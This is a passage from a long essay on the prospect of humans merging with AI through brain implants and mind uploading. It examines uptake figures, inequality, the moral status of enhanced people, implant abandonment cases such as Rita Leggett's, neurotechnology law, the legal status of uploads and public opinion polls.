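Cochlear implants are a better guide to how brain implants might spread, because they work well and have been on sale since the 1980s. D'Haese, Van de Heyning and colleagues (2026), in *Trends in Adult Cochlear Implant Access and Uptake*, calculated that in 2019 only about 2.5% of people with profound hearing loss worldwide had one. In most rich countries the figure was 20% or less. US uptake rose from 6% in 2010 to 11% in 2015, but had reached only 12% by 2018. By contrast, about 75% of people with the most severe hearing loss use hearing aids, which don't require an operation.

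D'Haese works for a company that makes the implants, and some of the national counts came from internet searches. But *Updated Guidelines for Best Practice in the Audiological Management of Adults* also gives a very low figure, one in twenty eligible people.

Cost is part of the reason. *Equitable access to cochlear implants* puts the price in the United States at $40,000 to $60,000 without insurance, and patients then need speech therapy and long-term checkups. According to *Integrating Computational Modelling into the Ecosystem of Cochlear Implantation*, about 80% of people with disabling hearing loss live in low- and middle-income countries, where these lifelong costs are especially hard to afford.

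Surgery is also slow to expand. Giving eight billion people a brain implant within twenty years would take 400 million operations a year. A surgical robot doing ten operations a day, 250 days a year, would complete 2,500, so the world would need 160,000 robots, each with a staffed operating room. An interface that worked without surgery, as Conduit and Subsense hope theirs will, could spread much more as phones did.

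### When a lead grows faster than prices fall

People who start late could fall further behind even if every upgrade gets cheaper. Suppose one unit of enhancement costs $100,000 and the price halves every six years. Early buyers use their better memory and reasoning to earn more and buy more units, doubling their total every three years. After six years, a newcomer would need four units at $50,000 each, or $200,000, to match someone who started with one.

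| Year | Units early buyers have | Price of one unit | Cost of matching them | Cost if their units doubled every 12 years instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 6 | 4 | $50,000 | $200,000 | $71,000 |
| 12 | 16 | $25,000 | $400,000 | $50,000 |
| 18 | 64 | $12,500 | $800,000 | $35,000 |

Amina has $25,000 to spend, so she can afford her first unit in year 12. Kurzweil is right that she eventually gets what the early buyers started with, but by then they have 16 units. If she waits until year 18, she can buy two, but they have 64. In the last column, the early buyers' lead grows more slowly than the price falls, so matching them gets cheaper every year and the inequality shrinks by itself.

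Nobody knows which column is more realistic. The lead would stop growing if enhancement had a ceiling, as vaccination does. A child who gets a measles vaccine late catches up completely, because nobody can be more than fully protected. But Kurzweil expects minds to expand by a factor of many millions, which would leave a lot of room for the lead to grow.

How much the lead matters to Amina depends on why she wants the upgrade. If she wants to avoid dementia, her one unit could help her however many units other people have. If she wants a place at a law school with 200 seats, it helps only if it puts her ahead of other applicants. Economists call places like these positional goods, and lowering their price doesn't increase their number.

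The early buyers might also use their abilities to help everyone else. *‘Beyond’ Human Enhancement*, which examines the debate from the perspective of developing countries, attributes to Bostrom and Sandberg the claim that a more intelligent society would eventually become more equal. That could happen, but intelligence also helps people keep wealth for themselves.

### Whether enhanced people would count for more

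Philosophers also disagree about whether enhanced people could have a higher moral status. A being has higher moral status than another if it counts for more in its own right, as most people think a person counts for more than a sheep.

Buchanan (2012), in *Still unconvinced, but still tentative*, argues that enhancement would not give anyone a higher moral status than other persons. He thinks anyone has the status of a person if they can be accountable for reasons, which roughly means they can justify what they do and respond to other people's justifications. Being better at this does not raise their status. A brilliant judge has no stronger right to life than a muddled one, and vastly superior beings would be more admirable than us but would not have a higher status.

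Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, replies that there could be another, higher threshold. A school teaching Spanish may put students of slightly different abilities in the same intermediate class, but a student who improves enough moves to the advanced one. Similarly, all humans might share one moral status, while radically enhanced "post-persons" have a higher one.

Buchanan asks what the threshold would be for a moral status higher than that of persons. Agar answers that we shouldn't expect to be able to describe it, because anyone who really understood how post-persons reason could reason that way too. We already know of three levels, since rocks have no moral status, sheep have some and persons have more. Agar thinks there is probably a fourth, because there seems to be no limit to how far reasoning can improve.

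Agar generalizes from only three examples, one of which is a rock, and that is weak evidence. Buchanan can also say that people differ from sheep in kind, because sheep can't justify their actions at all, whereas enhanced people would only be better at it than we are. Gray (2020) argues in *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer* that radical enhancement might lower moral status. But Agar doesn't claim to be certain. He compares the danger to climate change, where even a moderate chance of disaster is a reason to act.

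The disaster Agar has in mind could happen even if post-persons always treated us as morality requires. Most people accept that in an extreme emergency it can be right to sacrifice a few people to save many, for example by sending workers to their deaths to stop a nuclear reactor from destroying a town. They don't accept killing people in medical experiments just because the results would be useful, but they do accept killing monkeys for that reason. Agar fears that post-persons could be justified in treating us as we treat monkeys, and that our close relation to post-persons would make us good test subjects. He also doesn't expect us to share in the benefits. No hospital would put a monkey ahead of a human patient for a new Parkinson's treatment, even if researchers had developed it by experimenting on monkeys.

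Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, is sympathetic to the idea that post-persons (beings with a higher moral status than persons) are possible, but denies that creating them would necessarily be wrong. Agar assumes that post-persons would never mistreat us, yet he bases his prediction of how we would fare on people's treatment of animals, which is often immoral. If morality requires people to compensate those they harm, post-persons would compensate us, and we might be no worse off.

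Douglas (2013), in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, argues that even if unenhanced people lost some of their protection from harm, the distribution of protection across all beings need not get worse. He adds that the value of the post-persons' own lives could outweigh any harm to us. He imagines a godlike observer deciding whether to add people to a world of non-human animals. The animals would be worse off, but it isn't clear that adding people would be wrong. Anyone who became a post-person would also benefit, because sacrificing them would be harder to justify. Rakić (2015), in *We Must Create Beings with Moral Standing Superior to Our Own*, goes further, arguing that we have a duty to create such beings.

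The argument about compensation would give unenhanced people some comfort, but the argument about outweighing would give them none, just as the animals in Douglas's story have no reason to welcome us. Supporters of merger also can't use the outweighing argument to defend the scope premise, because it allows some people to lose so that others can gain, and they promised that humanity as a whole would continue.

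### What follows for unenhanced people

If Buchanan is right, it would be wrong for enhanced people to experiment on unenhanced people, but enhanced people might still be given priority in many other ways. Suppose a hospital has one dose of a lifesaving drug and two patients. Marta has another 900 years to live because of her enhancements, and the other patient, who is unenhanced, has 40. Doctors who wanted to save as many years of life as possible would choose Marta, even if they didn't believe she had a higher moral status.

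Equal status also doesn't guarantee that others will respect it, since enslaved people were persons just as slaveholders were. Agar assumes that post-persons would behave well to show that unenhanced people would be in danger even then. For people who had to live among post-persons, the chance of bad behavior might be the bigger worry.

If Agar is right, the danger comes from upgrading only some people. Nobody would have to fear being sacrificed for post-persons if everyone became one. Agar concludes that we should not create any, but if other people were going to do so anyway, his argument would give everyone else a strong reason to become post-persons too. People who could not merge for medical reasons would then be in the most danger.

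### Pressure to join

In *The Singularity*, Kurzweil (2001) predicted that people who don't upgrade "really won't notice" the change, because machines would meet all their needs and seem to be their "transcendent servants". This would take only a tiny fraction of the machines' thinking. He has also remarked, much more ominously, that people who don't upgrade won't be around for long to influence the debate. Even in the pleasant version, they would be comfortable only as long as someone else kept providing for them, and they would have little say in whether that continued.

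In Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), Kurzweil also predicts that refusal of brain interfaces will fade, as refusal of phones did. Some people who once refused to get a smartphone came to like them, but others gave in because their bank or employer expected them to have one. If people accepted brain implants under similar pressure, high uptake would not show that they wanted to merge with AI.

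Competition can make people upgrade even when they would all prefer that nobody did. Suppose two lawyers share 100 clients equally, and an upgrade costs as much as 10 clients bring in. If only one lawyer upgrades, she gets 80 clients and her rival gets 20. After paying for the upgrade, she has the equivalent of 70 clients instead of 50. If her rival upgrades, she ends up with 40 by upgrading too, instead of 20. So both upgrade, and each has 40 instead of the original 50. The upgrades might still be worthwhile overall, because clients may get better legal advice.

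A lawyer's choice about whether to get a brain implant can still be free even if she would lose clients by refusing. A surgeon who won't learn a better technique has no right to keep her patients. But an implant changes someone's brain, and if every employer preferred people who had one, refusing could mean never working again. A person is free to refuse an implant only if she can still make a living and take part in politics without one.

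Refusing enhancement could also make someone look like a worse person. Douglas has argued that unenhanced people would benefit from living among people whose characters had been improved. *Moral enhancement and those left behind* replies that standards of praise and blame would rise. If nearly everyone had an implant that kept them patient, people might blame a woman without one much more than they would today for snapping at a colleague after a bad night's sleep.

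### Subsidies, exemptions and bans

The obvious remedy for unequal access is to pay for people who can't afford to merge. *Human Enhancement, Bioethics, and Moral Diversity* (Cherry and Fan, 2026) reports that some supporters of enhancement think this may be morally required, to make up for the unequal way nature distributes talent. At $50,000 each, about what a cochlear implant costs in the United States, implants for eight billion people would cost $400 trillion. That is more than three times annual world economic output, though the price would presumably fall.

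Money might not be enough to make access equal. D'Haese and colleagues cite a 2016 review of six developed countries, which found that fewer than 10% of eligible adults had a cochlear implant, whether the country relied on insurance or government funding. Many patients were afraid of surgery, and many doctors didn't know whom to refer. But uptake among children was close to 100% in some countries, so a health system can get an implant to nearly everyone who needs it.

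A one-time subsidy would also do little for Amina if the early buyers' lead kept doubling. Kurzweil has talked about a stipend for everybody, according to TWiT's *Beyond AGI*. A stipend could keep her out of poverty, but it would have to double every six years to keep her level with the early buyers in the example.

People who refuse enhancement need legal protection more than money. A law could forbid employers and schools to require an implant, though it would be much harder to stop clients from choosing an enhanced lawyer. Most chess tournaments already ban computers, and people still enjoy watching humans play. Governments could similarly reserve jobs and seats in parliament for unenhanced people, although their representatives might struggle to understand laws that enhanced colleagues had written. These protections would last only as long as enhanced people supported them.

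Defenders of enhancement also argue that a ban would unjustly deny some people a great benefit just because others couldn't have it yet. Hospitals transplant kidneys even though there are too few for everyone. A ban also might not produce equality. Families already travel to countries such as India for cheaper cochlear implants, and rich people could travel to get a banned enhancement while everyone else went without.

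This is a strong argument against banning a treatment that prevents dementia. It is weaker against banning an upgrade used mainly to beat other people, since sports authorities ban doping even though athletes would choose it. Lawmakers may not be able to allow one and ban the other, because the same memory implant could protect Amina from dementia and help her win a law school place that would otherwise go to someone else.

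## Who would control the transition

So far patients, companies and regulators have made most of the decisions about how people merge with AI, one device at a time, whereas subsidies and bans depend on a government deciding. Implant surgery also shifts power from patients to companies, because an implant is hard to remove and its maker may be the only company able to keep it working.

### Rita Leggett's implant

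Rita Leggett, an Australian, had severe epilepsy from age three, with seizures so violent and unpredictable that she could not go to the supermarket alone. In 2010, aged 49, she joined a 15-person trial of an implant made by NeuroVista. Electrodes recorded her brain activity, and a small computer looked for patterns that came before a seizure and warned her in time to take a drug. Miami Herald's *Tiny computer in woman’s brain changed her life* reports that she had about three seizures a month before the two-year trial and none during it. She started driving, and felt that she had become a new person and was one with the device.

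Then NeuroVista went bankrupt, because investors were uneasy about a product that required opening the skull. The implant's battery lasted only three years. Leggett tried to buy her device, and her husband was willing to take out a second mortgage for it. The company refused, partly because the implant contained proprietary parts, according to *Neural Implants* (Saver and Saver, 2026). Leggett was the last participant to have the implant removed, and her seizures returned. At 62 she was still grieving for the implant, which she called "a part of me."

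Frederic Gilbert, Marcello Ienca and Mark Cook published her case in 2023. They argued that taking the implant out had violated her right to mental integrity, and Ienca compared it to removing an organ without consent.

Leggett's implant did none of her thinking, yet losing it changed her whole life. Someone whose memory or reasoning ran partly on a company's equipment would presumably depend on that company even more. But her grief does not show that the implant was literally part of her mind, since people also grieve for guide dogs. Her reaction may also have been atypical. Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2017) interviewed six patients with implants of this kind for *Embodiment and Estrangement*, and *Narrative Devices* reports that only two of them described a change in their sense of self.

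### Consent before and after

People who join such trials may agree in writing to have the device surgically removed when the trial ends. Zhao and Lin (2026), in *Consent in flux*, accept that this consent can be valid when given, but doubt that it still settles whether the device should be removed after the participant has come to rely on it. She could not have known beforehand what losing it would be like. They propose asking participants for their consent again at intervals, and treating a decision to leave a study separately from consent to removal.

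Some developers are less troubled. One interviewed for *Developer perspectives on the ethics of AI-driven neural implants* called the end of support a gray area, because researchers repeatedly tell participants that they may not benefit. That is a weak answer to someone who has just had two years without a seizure, though it is fair to someone who got nothing from a trial.

A second round of consent would not have saved Leggett's implant, though, because the bankrupt company could not have supported it without money set aside for that purpose. Saver and Saver recommend that companies put funds for later care in escrow, where a third party holds them.

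Asking again would also be less informative if the device could change what its user wanted. Leggett's implant only gave warnings, so there is little reason to doubt that her wish to keep it was her own. If an implant adjusted a patient's moods, doctors might want to switch it off before asking, but the patient might then answer during a relapse.

### When the maker stops helping

Leggett was in an experiment, but people with commercial implants can lose support too. More than 350 people received the Argus II, a retinal implant from Second Sight that gave blind people a crude form of vision. Fierce Biotech's *'Fantastic technology and a lousy company'* reports that Second Sight began phasing it out in 2019 and then nearly collapsed financially. According to Science Friday, Barbara Campbell had used hers for four years when it beeped and shut down in a New York subway station as she was about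 to go down the stairs.

The Argus II users depended on their implants whether or not they felt the devices were part of them. Other implants may not lose support as theirs did. Surgeons have placed more than a million cochlear implants, and companies are less likely to abandon a product with that many users. But the first devices for merging with AI would, like the Argus II, have few users and come from young companies.

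A company can also leave an implant in place but keep control of its software. Autonomic Technologies halted trials of a stimulator for cluster headaches in 2019, after more than 700 people had used it. Saver and Saver report that the company would not let users adjust the software their implants needed. The users got access only after another company bought the rights.

American courts have not recognized a right to continue an experimental treatment after a trial ends, according to *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Post-Trial Access* (Foulkes, Versalovic and colleagues, 2026). In one case, people with Parkinson's disease sued the drug company Amgen to keep supplying an experimental treatment. They lost because Amgen was not a party to their consent forms and had made them no clear promise. A court might be more sympathetic to someone with a brain implant, but there is no guarantee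 that it would be.

One proposal is to treat the implant as part of the person. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* argues that if Clark and Chalmers are right that Otto's notebook is part of his mind, the legal right to mental integrity could protect a brain implant. Philosophers have disputed the notebook claim since 1998, so patients might prefer a right that didn't depend on it. In *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech*, Bublitz, Chandler and colleagues (2025) start instead from the legal principle, held since the abolition of slavery, that nobody can own another person's body. They want to extend this principle to implants and the AI that runs them. They worry about "app stores" for the brain and monthly subscriptions.

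Owning an implant would help someone if its manufacturer wanted it back, but she would still need batteries, repairs and security updates. Getting them would require a manufacturer with a legal duty to provide them and enough money to do so.

### The law in late 2026

Most new laws on neurotechnology protect data collected from the brain but do little to keep devices running. The broadest text is the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which UNESCO's 194 member states adopted in November 2025. It asks governments to forbid coercion and to make any use at work voluntary, with workers able to opt out at any time. It also says that companies should need explicit consent or another legal basis to collect neural data, and that healthy children should not use the technology to improve their performance. The Recommendation is not legally binding, according to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO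 Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics*.

Chile went further in 2021, when it amended its constitution to require that the law protect brain activity and information from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had championed the change, then sued the American company Emotiv over brain recordings it had kept from a headset he bought. In August 2023 the Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete the recordings and told Chilean authorities to examine the device.

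In the United States, the federal health privacy law covers doctors and insurers but often not the companies that make devices. Some states have started to fill the gap:

- Colorado requires companies to get consent before they process neural data, but only if the data are for identifying someone.
- California lets people see and delete their neural data and limit how companies use them.
- Montana requires consent to collect neural data and separate consent for some later uses.

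The federal MIND Act, which three senators introduced in September 2025, would have the Federal Trade Commission study how companies handle neural data and recommend rules. It would not itself give anyone a right over their data.

None of these laws would have kept Leggett's implant in her head. They also barely address whether companies may sell implants to healthy people. Bublitz and colleagues found no country with clear and specific rules on such sales. The European Union has put brain stimulators worn outside the head in its highest risk class, but it postponed a decision on implanted ones.

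Governments also want the industry to grow. In March 2026 China became the first country to approve an invasive brain-computer interface for clinical use, a device that helps paralyzed people move a hand. Its latest five-year plan makes brain interfaces a strategic industry. A state with that ambition may be slow to restrict the technology and could be tempted to use it on soldiers or prisoners. UNESCO's text opposes using neurotechnology for social control but relies on governments to restrain themselves.

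### An upload on someone else's computer

Leggett could argue with NeuroVista and tell her story to reporters, but an upload could do neither if the company hosting it paused the program. No court has ruled on the legal status of an upload, but the law recognizes only human beings and organizations such as companies as persons, so courts would probably treat an upload as software.

| What the host does | To a living person | To an upload, under present law |
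|---|---|---|
| Pauses her for ten years | False imprisonment | Stops a program |
| Rewrites her memories | Assault | Edits a file |
| Makes a thousand copies | Impossible | Copies a file |
| Sells her | Slavery | Sells software |
| Deletes her | Murder | Deletes a file |

Suppose a scan destroys Ruth's brain and a company runs the upload. Ruth is legally dead, and her heirs get her house. Before the scan, she could have signed a contract with the company and left money in a trust to pay for the computer, and her trustees could sue if the company broke the contract. Laws against hacking would protect the company's machines from outsiders. Laws against slavery, torture and murder would protect the upload only if a court or parliament first decided it was a person, and someone else would have to bring the case.

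Privacy law could even endanger uploads. If the scan had left Ruth alive, the upload might count as data about her, and she could demand that the company erase it. Deletion was a good remedy for Girardi, whose recordings were not conscious, but it would kill a conscious upload.

Asking an upload for consent would not be much of a safeguard either. Suppose Ruth's upload had only a 1% chance of agreeing to work for nothing, depending on its mood and how the company asked. If the company started 300 copies and varied the conversation slightly with each, there would be about a 95% chance that at least one would agree. The company could then delete the others and make more copies of that one, whose consent would be sincere even though the company had engineered it.

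Making uploads legal persons would solve part of this but make voting difficult. If every copy had a vote, whoever could afford a million copies could win an election. If all the copies shared one vote, they would have to agree on how to use it, although they might have led separate lives for years.

Torres asks who would own the computers that digital minds run on, and Truthdig raises the possibility of autocrats torturing uploads forever. That case is extreme, but the danger is real, because a biological prisoner eventually dies, while whoever runs the computers could restart an upload indefinitely. Uploads could also be harmed without cruelty, since early ones would probably be so expensive to run that a company would have a business reason to pause anyone whose money ran out. Legislators would need to settle uploads' rights before the first upload exists, because an upload without rights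 would be in a poor position to campaign for them.

### Selling the interface and building the AI

Altman and Musk both build AI, warn of its dangers and have helped found companies that develop brain interfaces. The more frightening AI becomes, the more people might pay for an interface, and the belief that merging will save humanity could weaken demands to slow AI down. Brain data could also be valuable for building AI. Bublitz and colleagues report that Synchron, an implant company working with Apple, sees its devices as a way to collect neural data from whole populations to train AI.

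When people who warn about AI also sell brain interfaces, their conflict of interest is a reason not to let them judge how dangerous AI is, whether merging would help, and whether their product is safe enough. Their warnings could still be true. Altman argued for a merge years before he had a company to sell one, and many people with no interface to sell also worry about AI.

The builders argue that somebody has to go first, that private companies move faster than governments, and that nobody has to buy the result. Altman wrote in a 2025 post that users should have a lot of freedom within broad limits that society sets. The builders' argument is strong for medical implants, because someone who can barely speak should not have to wait for the world to agree on humanity's future before getting a speech decoder.

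The argument from individual choice is less convincing when people merge to defend themselves against AI. A customer can choose whether to get an implant, but she can't choose whether OpenAI builds the AI that makes her feel she needs one. She is like someone living downstream of a factory who can choose to buy a water filter but has no say in what goes into the river. If the company building the AI also sells the implants, she has good reason to want somebody else to decide what AI gets built.

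### A change nobody chose

A society could merge with AI through voluntary decisions and still reach an outcome that most of its members did not want. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described how small differences between people can produce this kind of result. In a town of 100 people, for example, one person might get an implant because she likes new gadgets. A second will get one once somebody else has, a third once two people have, and so on until the last gives in because the other 99 have implants. Everyone ends up with an implant without being forced, even though 90 of them might have voted beforehand for a town with none.

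If the third person had moved away, only two people would have gotten implants, because the fourth was waiting until three others had them. Nearly identical towns could therefore end up with everyone having implants or almost no one having them, and neither outcome would be much evidence of what people wanted.

Supporters of merger can reply that most large changes have happened without a collective decision, and that such changes need not be bad. Nobody voted for cities or for the spread of English, and few people would undo them. Majorities can also choose badly, and a majority that dislikes implants has no obvious right to forbid them to everyone else. But people who regret living in a city can move away, while people who had uploaded by having their brains scanned and destroyed could not go back. The lack of a collective decision would therefore matter much more for this kind of uploading.

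Humanity has no procedure for deciding whether to merge with AI. Altman wrote in 2017 that merging would need worldwide coordination, and that such coordination does not happen quickly. UNESCO's member states spent two years negotiating a nonbinding text that does not address whether humans should merge with AI. Its main recommendation on enhancement is that national rules should not worsen inequality, permit discrimination or compromise human dignity.

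Bublitz and colleagues propose a moratorium on selling brain implants for non-medical purposes. It would last until researchers had developed a test for harmful effects on users' minds and governments had working rules. They admit that moratoriums have a mixed record, though the one on editing the genes of future children has won wide acceptance. Anyone who thinks merging is our only protection from AI will see a moratorium as a dangerous delay, but a few years' wait would do little harm now, because healthy people have little use for today's implants and medical research could continue. A moratorium would be much more disruptive once millions of people had implants and companies depended on selling them upgrades.

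## What the public thinks of brain implants, enhancement and uploading

A moratorium on brain implants for healthy people would probably be popular in Britain and the United States, where most people say they don't want an implant.

In the newest large poll, from December 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 7,352 British adults about a more extreme future, taken from science fiction, in which humanity has become a single connected mind. There would be no crime or conflict, but one consciousness would direct everybody's efforts and nobody would have free will. Eleven percent thought this would be better than the present, 60% thought it would be worse and 29% didn't know. This future is close to the hive mind that Torres fears. But the question specified that free will would disappear, so the answers reveal little about how people would see a merger that left them with free will.

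People are more open to less invasive devices. EconoTimes' *Survey Finds 39% Would Use Noninvasive Brain Devices* covers a survey of 500 American consumers published in November 2026. Thirty-nine percent were interested in noninvasive brain sensing to help with sleep, focus or mood, and 29% would use devices they could control by thought. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz ran the survey and expects such products to become a consumer market, so it has a stake in the result. Neither poll asked people whether they would let an AI do part of their thinking.

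### A chip in a healthy brain

The best earlier figures come from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, which surveyed 4,726 American adults in 2016. Pew described a surgical implant that would make a healthy person much better at concentrating and processing information. According to UPI (2016), 69% were worried about the idea and 34% were enthusiastic, with some people both. About two-thirds did not want the implant for themselves.

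Pew surveyed 10,260 adults in November 2021, when it asked about the subject again, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Public remains wary about brain chips, other biotechnology*. Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement* (2022) reported that 56% thought widespread use of brain chips to process information faster and more accurately would be a bad idea for society, 13% thought it would be a good idea and 31% were not sure. Twenty percent would want a chip and 78% would not.

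Sixty-two percent of these people expected the chips to make workers more productive, and 59% expected more innovation. But only 24% thought people would make better decisions, and 78% expected the chips to come into use before anyone fully understood how they affect health. When Pew asked people to choose between two statements, 63% said using the chips would be meddling with nature and crossing a line, while 35% said it would be no different from other ways that humans try to better themselves.

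In February 2024, a month after Arbaugh's operation, YouGov asked people in 17 countries and territories whether they would consider getting a chip implanted in their brain. In the United States, 11% said they would and 76% said they would not. Privacy SOS's *Most Americans aren’t comfortable with brain-computer interface, drone technology* reports an earlier poll by Pew and Smithsonian magazine, in which 72% of Americans were not interested in an implant to improve their memory or mental capacity. The questions differ too much for small differences in the results to be meaningful, but there is no sign that Americans have become more willing to get an implant.

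### What changes the answers

People are much more favorable toward brain implants that treat an illness. In Pew's 2021 survey, 77% favored implants that would help paralyzed people move, and only 8% opposed them. Sixty-four percent favored using implants to treat age-related decline in mental abilities. Only 25% favored implants that would let people search the internet by thought, and 42% opposed them.

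People were almost evenly divided on implants that turn thoughts into text, with 32% in favor and 34% against. The man with ALS who speaks through a decoder relies on a very similar implant. More people would probably have been in favor if the question had mentioned patients.

Between December 2023 and March 2024, El-Osta, Al Ammouri and colleagues asked 806 people in the UK which kinds of device they would personally consider for various purposes (*Community perspectives regarding brain-computer interfaces*, 2025). People could choose both an implant and a device that needs no surgery, so the rows in the table can add up to more than 100%.

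| Purpose | Would consider an implant | Would consider a device without surgery | Would consider neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete paralysis | 78% | 51% | 8% |
| Parkinson's disease | 65% | 59% | 7% |
| Dementia | 52% | 64% | 10% |
| Depression | 11% | 60% | 36% |
| Better memory, attention and so on | 13% | 48% | 45% |
| Greater strength or speed | 11% | 38% | 57% |

Only 13% would consider an implant to improve their minds, close to the 11% of British people who told YouGov they would consider a brain chip. But more than half would consider some kind of device for this purpose, so surgery accounts for much of the resistance. The distinction between treatment and enhancement doesn't fully explain people's views, since they were no keener on an implant to treat depression than on one to improve memory.

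In Pew's survey, 59% said enhancement chips would be more acceptable if people could turn the effects on and off, and 53% said the same about chips that didn't require surgery. About a third said neither change would make a difference.

In an experiment reported in *The effect of moral evaluations on the intention to use human augmentation*, Wehrle, Krahnen and colleagues (2026) gave each of 1,142 people in Germany one of twelve descriptions of a futuristic wearable brain interface. The descriptions varied in whether the device helped with sight, concentration or control of the hands, and in whether it restored a lost ability, maintained a normal one or improved it. People were more willing to use a device that restored an ability, and less willing to use one for concentration than one for sight or the hands.

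These differences matched how fair and morally right people judged the device to be. Once the researchers accounted for these judgments, neither the ability nor the purpose made any further difference. But the same people gave both ratings in one sitting, so some may have called a device unfair because they didn't want it. Average willingness was slightly positive, at 4.6 on a scale from 1 to 7. Volkswagen employs some of the researchers, and their second experiment was about brain interfaces for drivers.

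*Treatments approved, boosts eschewed* (Koverola, Kunnari and colleagues, 2022) reports six experiments on implants that improve thinking, which found the same preference for treatment over enhancement.

### Sex, religion, age and country

Women are more opposed to enhancement chips than men are. In Pew's survey, 61% of women thought the chips would be bad for society and 6% thought they would be good, compared with 50% and 20% of men. Opposition differs more between very religious and less religious people. Among the very religious, 68% called the chips a bad idea and 7% a good one, compared with 44% and 20% among the less religious.

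Age made little difference to whether people wanted a chip once Pew controlled for religion, education and sex. This counts against the idea that resistance will disappear as older people die, though today's children may grow up to feel differently.

Country matters more than any of these. In YouGov's 2024 poll, 38% of Indians would consider a brain chip, as would 35% of people in Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates. Britain and the United States were lowest at 11%. YouGov surveyed only city dwellers in India and only people online in Indonesia, which may have raised those two countries' figures. Opinion also varied within Asia, with 65% of people in Hong Kong and Singapore saying they would not consider a chip. YouGov's article gives no figure for mainland China, whose government is promoting the technology.

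Nearly all the detailed polls are American or European. Forecasts of how many humans would merge with AI shouldn't rely too heavily on American polls, since India has about four times as many people as the United States.

### Why people condemn uploading

For *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (2023), Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis surveyed 1,099 American adults between May and July 2023 and asked about uploading in two ways. One question included arguments that uploaded people might live longer, use fewer resources and be more intelligent, but might also be "no longer truly human" and neglect the real world. The other asked only whether people supported uploading. Sentience Institute's *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 59% were opposed.

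In the same survey, 71% of people with an opinion supported a global ban on developing "AI-enhanced humans", and 72% supported one on "robot-human hybrids". The figures were 63% and 65% when the institute first asked in 2021, but the 2023 survey put more emphasis on the risks of AI. The survey didn't define either term. Taken literally, the first ban could cover a paralyzed man whose implant uses AI, which is probably not what most people had in mind.

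Fewer people opposed uploading than wanted to ban enhancement, which is odd because uploading is far more drastic. The wording may be responsible, since some people tend to agree with whatever statement they are given in a survey. Agreeing meant opposition in the questions about bans, but support in the simpler question about uploading. Another sign of this habit in the survey is that 71% agreed that they supported government regulation to slow AI down and 37% agreed that they opposed it.

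Michael Laakasuo, a psychologist in Helsinki, has led several studies of why people condemn uploading. *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?*, a 2018 paper by Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, reports four studies with 952 participants in total. People were more critical of uploading if they cared more about moral purity, were more easily disgusted by sexual matters, or were older. People who knew a lot of science fiction or were more anxious about death were more approving.

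Laakasuo (2021) reports in *The dark path to eternal life* that people who score high on Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others for one's own ends, approve more of mind uploading. A link between approval and sexual disgust has also turned up repeatedly, but Laakasuo told PsyPost that the group "cannot make heads or tails" of it (*The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload*).

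Approval of mind uploading also varies with beliefs about death. In *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues, 2023), 1,007 people read a story about a scientist who injects himself with tiny robots that replace his neurons one by one and copy his brain's functions to a computer. His body collapses, and he wakes up inside the computer. On a scale from 1 to 7, approval averaged 4.6 among people who believed death is the end, 4.2 among those unsure and 3.9 among those who believed in an afterlife. People who felt strongly that their lives mattered approved less, but this feeling accounted for less than 4% of the variation in approval.

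The overall average was about 4.2, just above the midpoint, so these readers were not strongly opposed on average. They seem more favorable than the American public, perhaps partly because they were judging one scientist's choice rather than whether to support uploading for humanity.

These findings help explain who objects, but they don't show whether the objections are right. Someone who condemns uploading out of disgust could still be right that it would kill the person, even if longtime science fiction readers approve of it.

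### Whether people think the upload survives

Approval of uploading is also poor evidence that people think the uploaded person survives. In the 2023 story, the scientist wakes up in the computer, so readers didn't have to decide whether he had died. The researchers also had his body die so that readers wouldn't imagine two copies of the same mind. That leaves out the case that troubled Parfit's traveler, in which the original is still alive to see his replacement.

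In the 2018 studies, people who condemned suicide were more accepting of uploading, so they may not have thought that the procedure kills the person who chooses it.

In an older experiment, the psychologists Sergey Blok, George Newman and Lance Rips told people a story in which surgeons move a man named Jim's brain into a robot body, then asked whether the robot was still Jim. People tended to agree that it was only if his memories had survived. This suggests that memory matters a great deal to ordinary people. But Jim's own brain was inside the robot, so the result doesn't show that they would think he survived being scanned and uploaded to a computer, which philosophers are more inclined to call death than survival.

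### How far to trust the answers

Most people answering these questions have thought little about the subject. In El-Osta's survey, 65% of respondents had never heard of brain-computer interfaces, and only 5% of Americans told Pew they had heard a lot about chips for enhancement.

The people surveyed may also not represent the wider public. The 2023 uploading study and most of El-Osta's survey recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compared answers to the same questions from an American Prolific sample and a more representative one. The answers differed significantly on 82% of the questions. For example, 57% of the Prolific sample supported a ban on developing sentient AI, compared with 66% of the more representative sample. The Prolific sample was also less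 religious. Two-thirds of El-Osta's respondents were atheists, so the wider British public may be less willing to use these devices than the table suggests.

Even a poll with a perfect sample might not predict what people will think later. In a 1969 Harris poll, a majority of Americans thought in vitro fertilization (IVF) was against God's will. The first IVF baby was born in 1978, and soon a majority told pollsters they approved. More than ten million IVF children have been born since.

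Refusal predicted behavior much better with the Covid-19 vaccines. In January 2021 the health research organization KFF asked American adults whether they planned to get vaccinated, and it contacted the same people about six months later. Among those who had said they would definitely not get vaccinated, or would only if required, 76% were still unvaccinated, while 92% of those who had wanted a vaccine as soon as possible had gotten one.

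Like IVF in 1969, enhancement chips are something people have to imagine, whereas the vaccine already existed when people refused it. A safe and impressive device could therefore change many minds. But IVF gave infertile couples something they badly wanted and often couldn't get any other way. A healthy person who can already use a phone has less reason to overcome a dislike of brain surgery.

### Uptake and consent

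Most people could end up with brain chips even though 78% of American adults told Pew they would not want one. The 20% who said they would want one amount to about 50 million people, and if they all got chips, others might feel they had to follow. Pew found that 60% of Americans thought most people would feel pressure to get an implant if implants became common.

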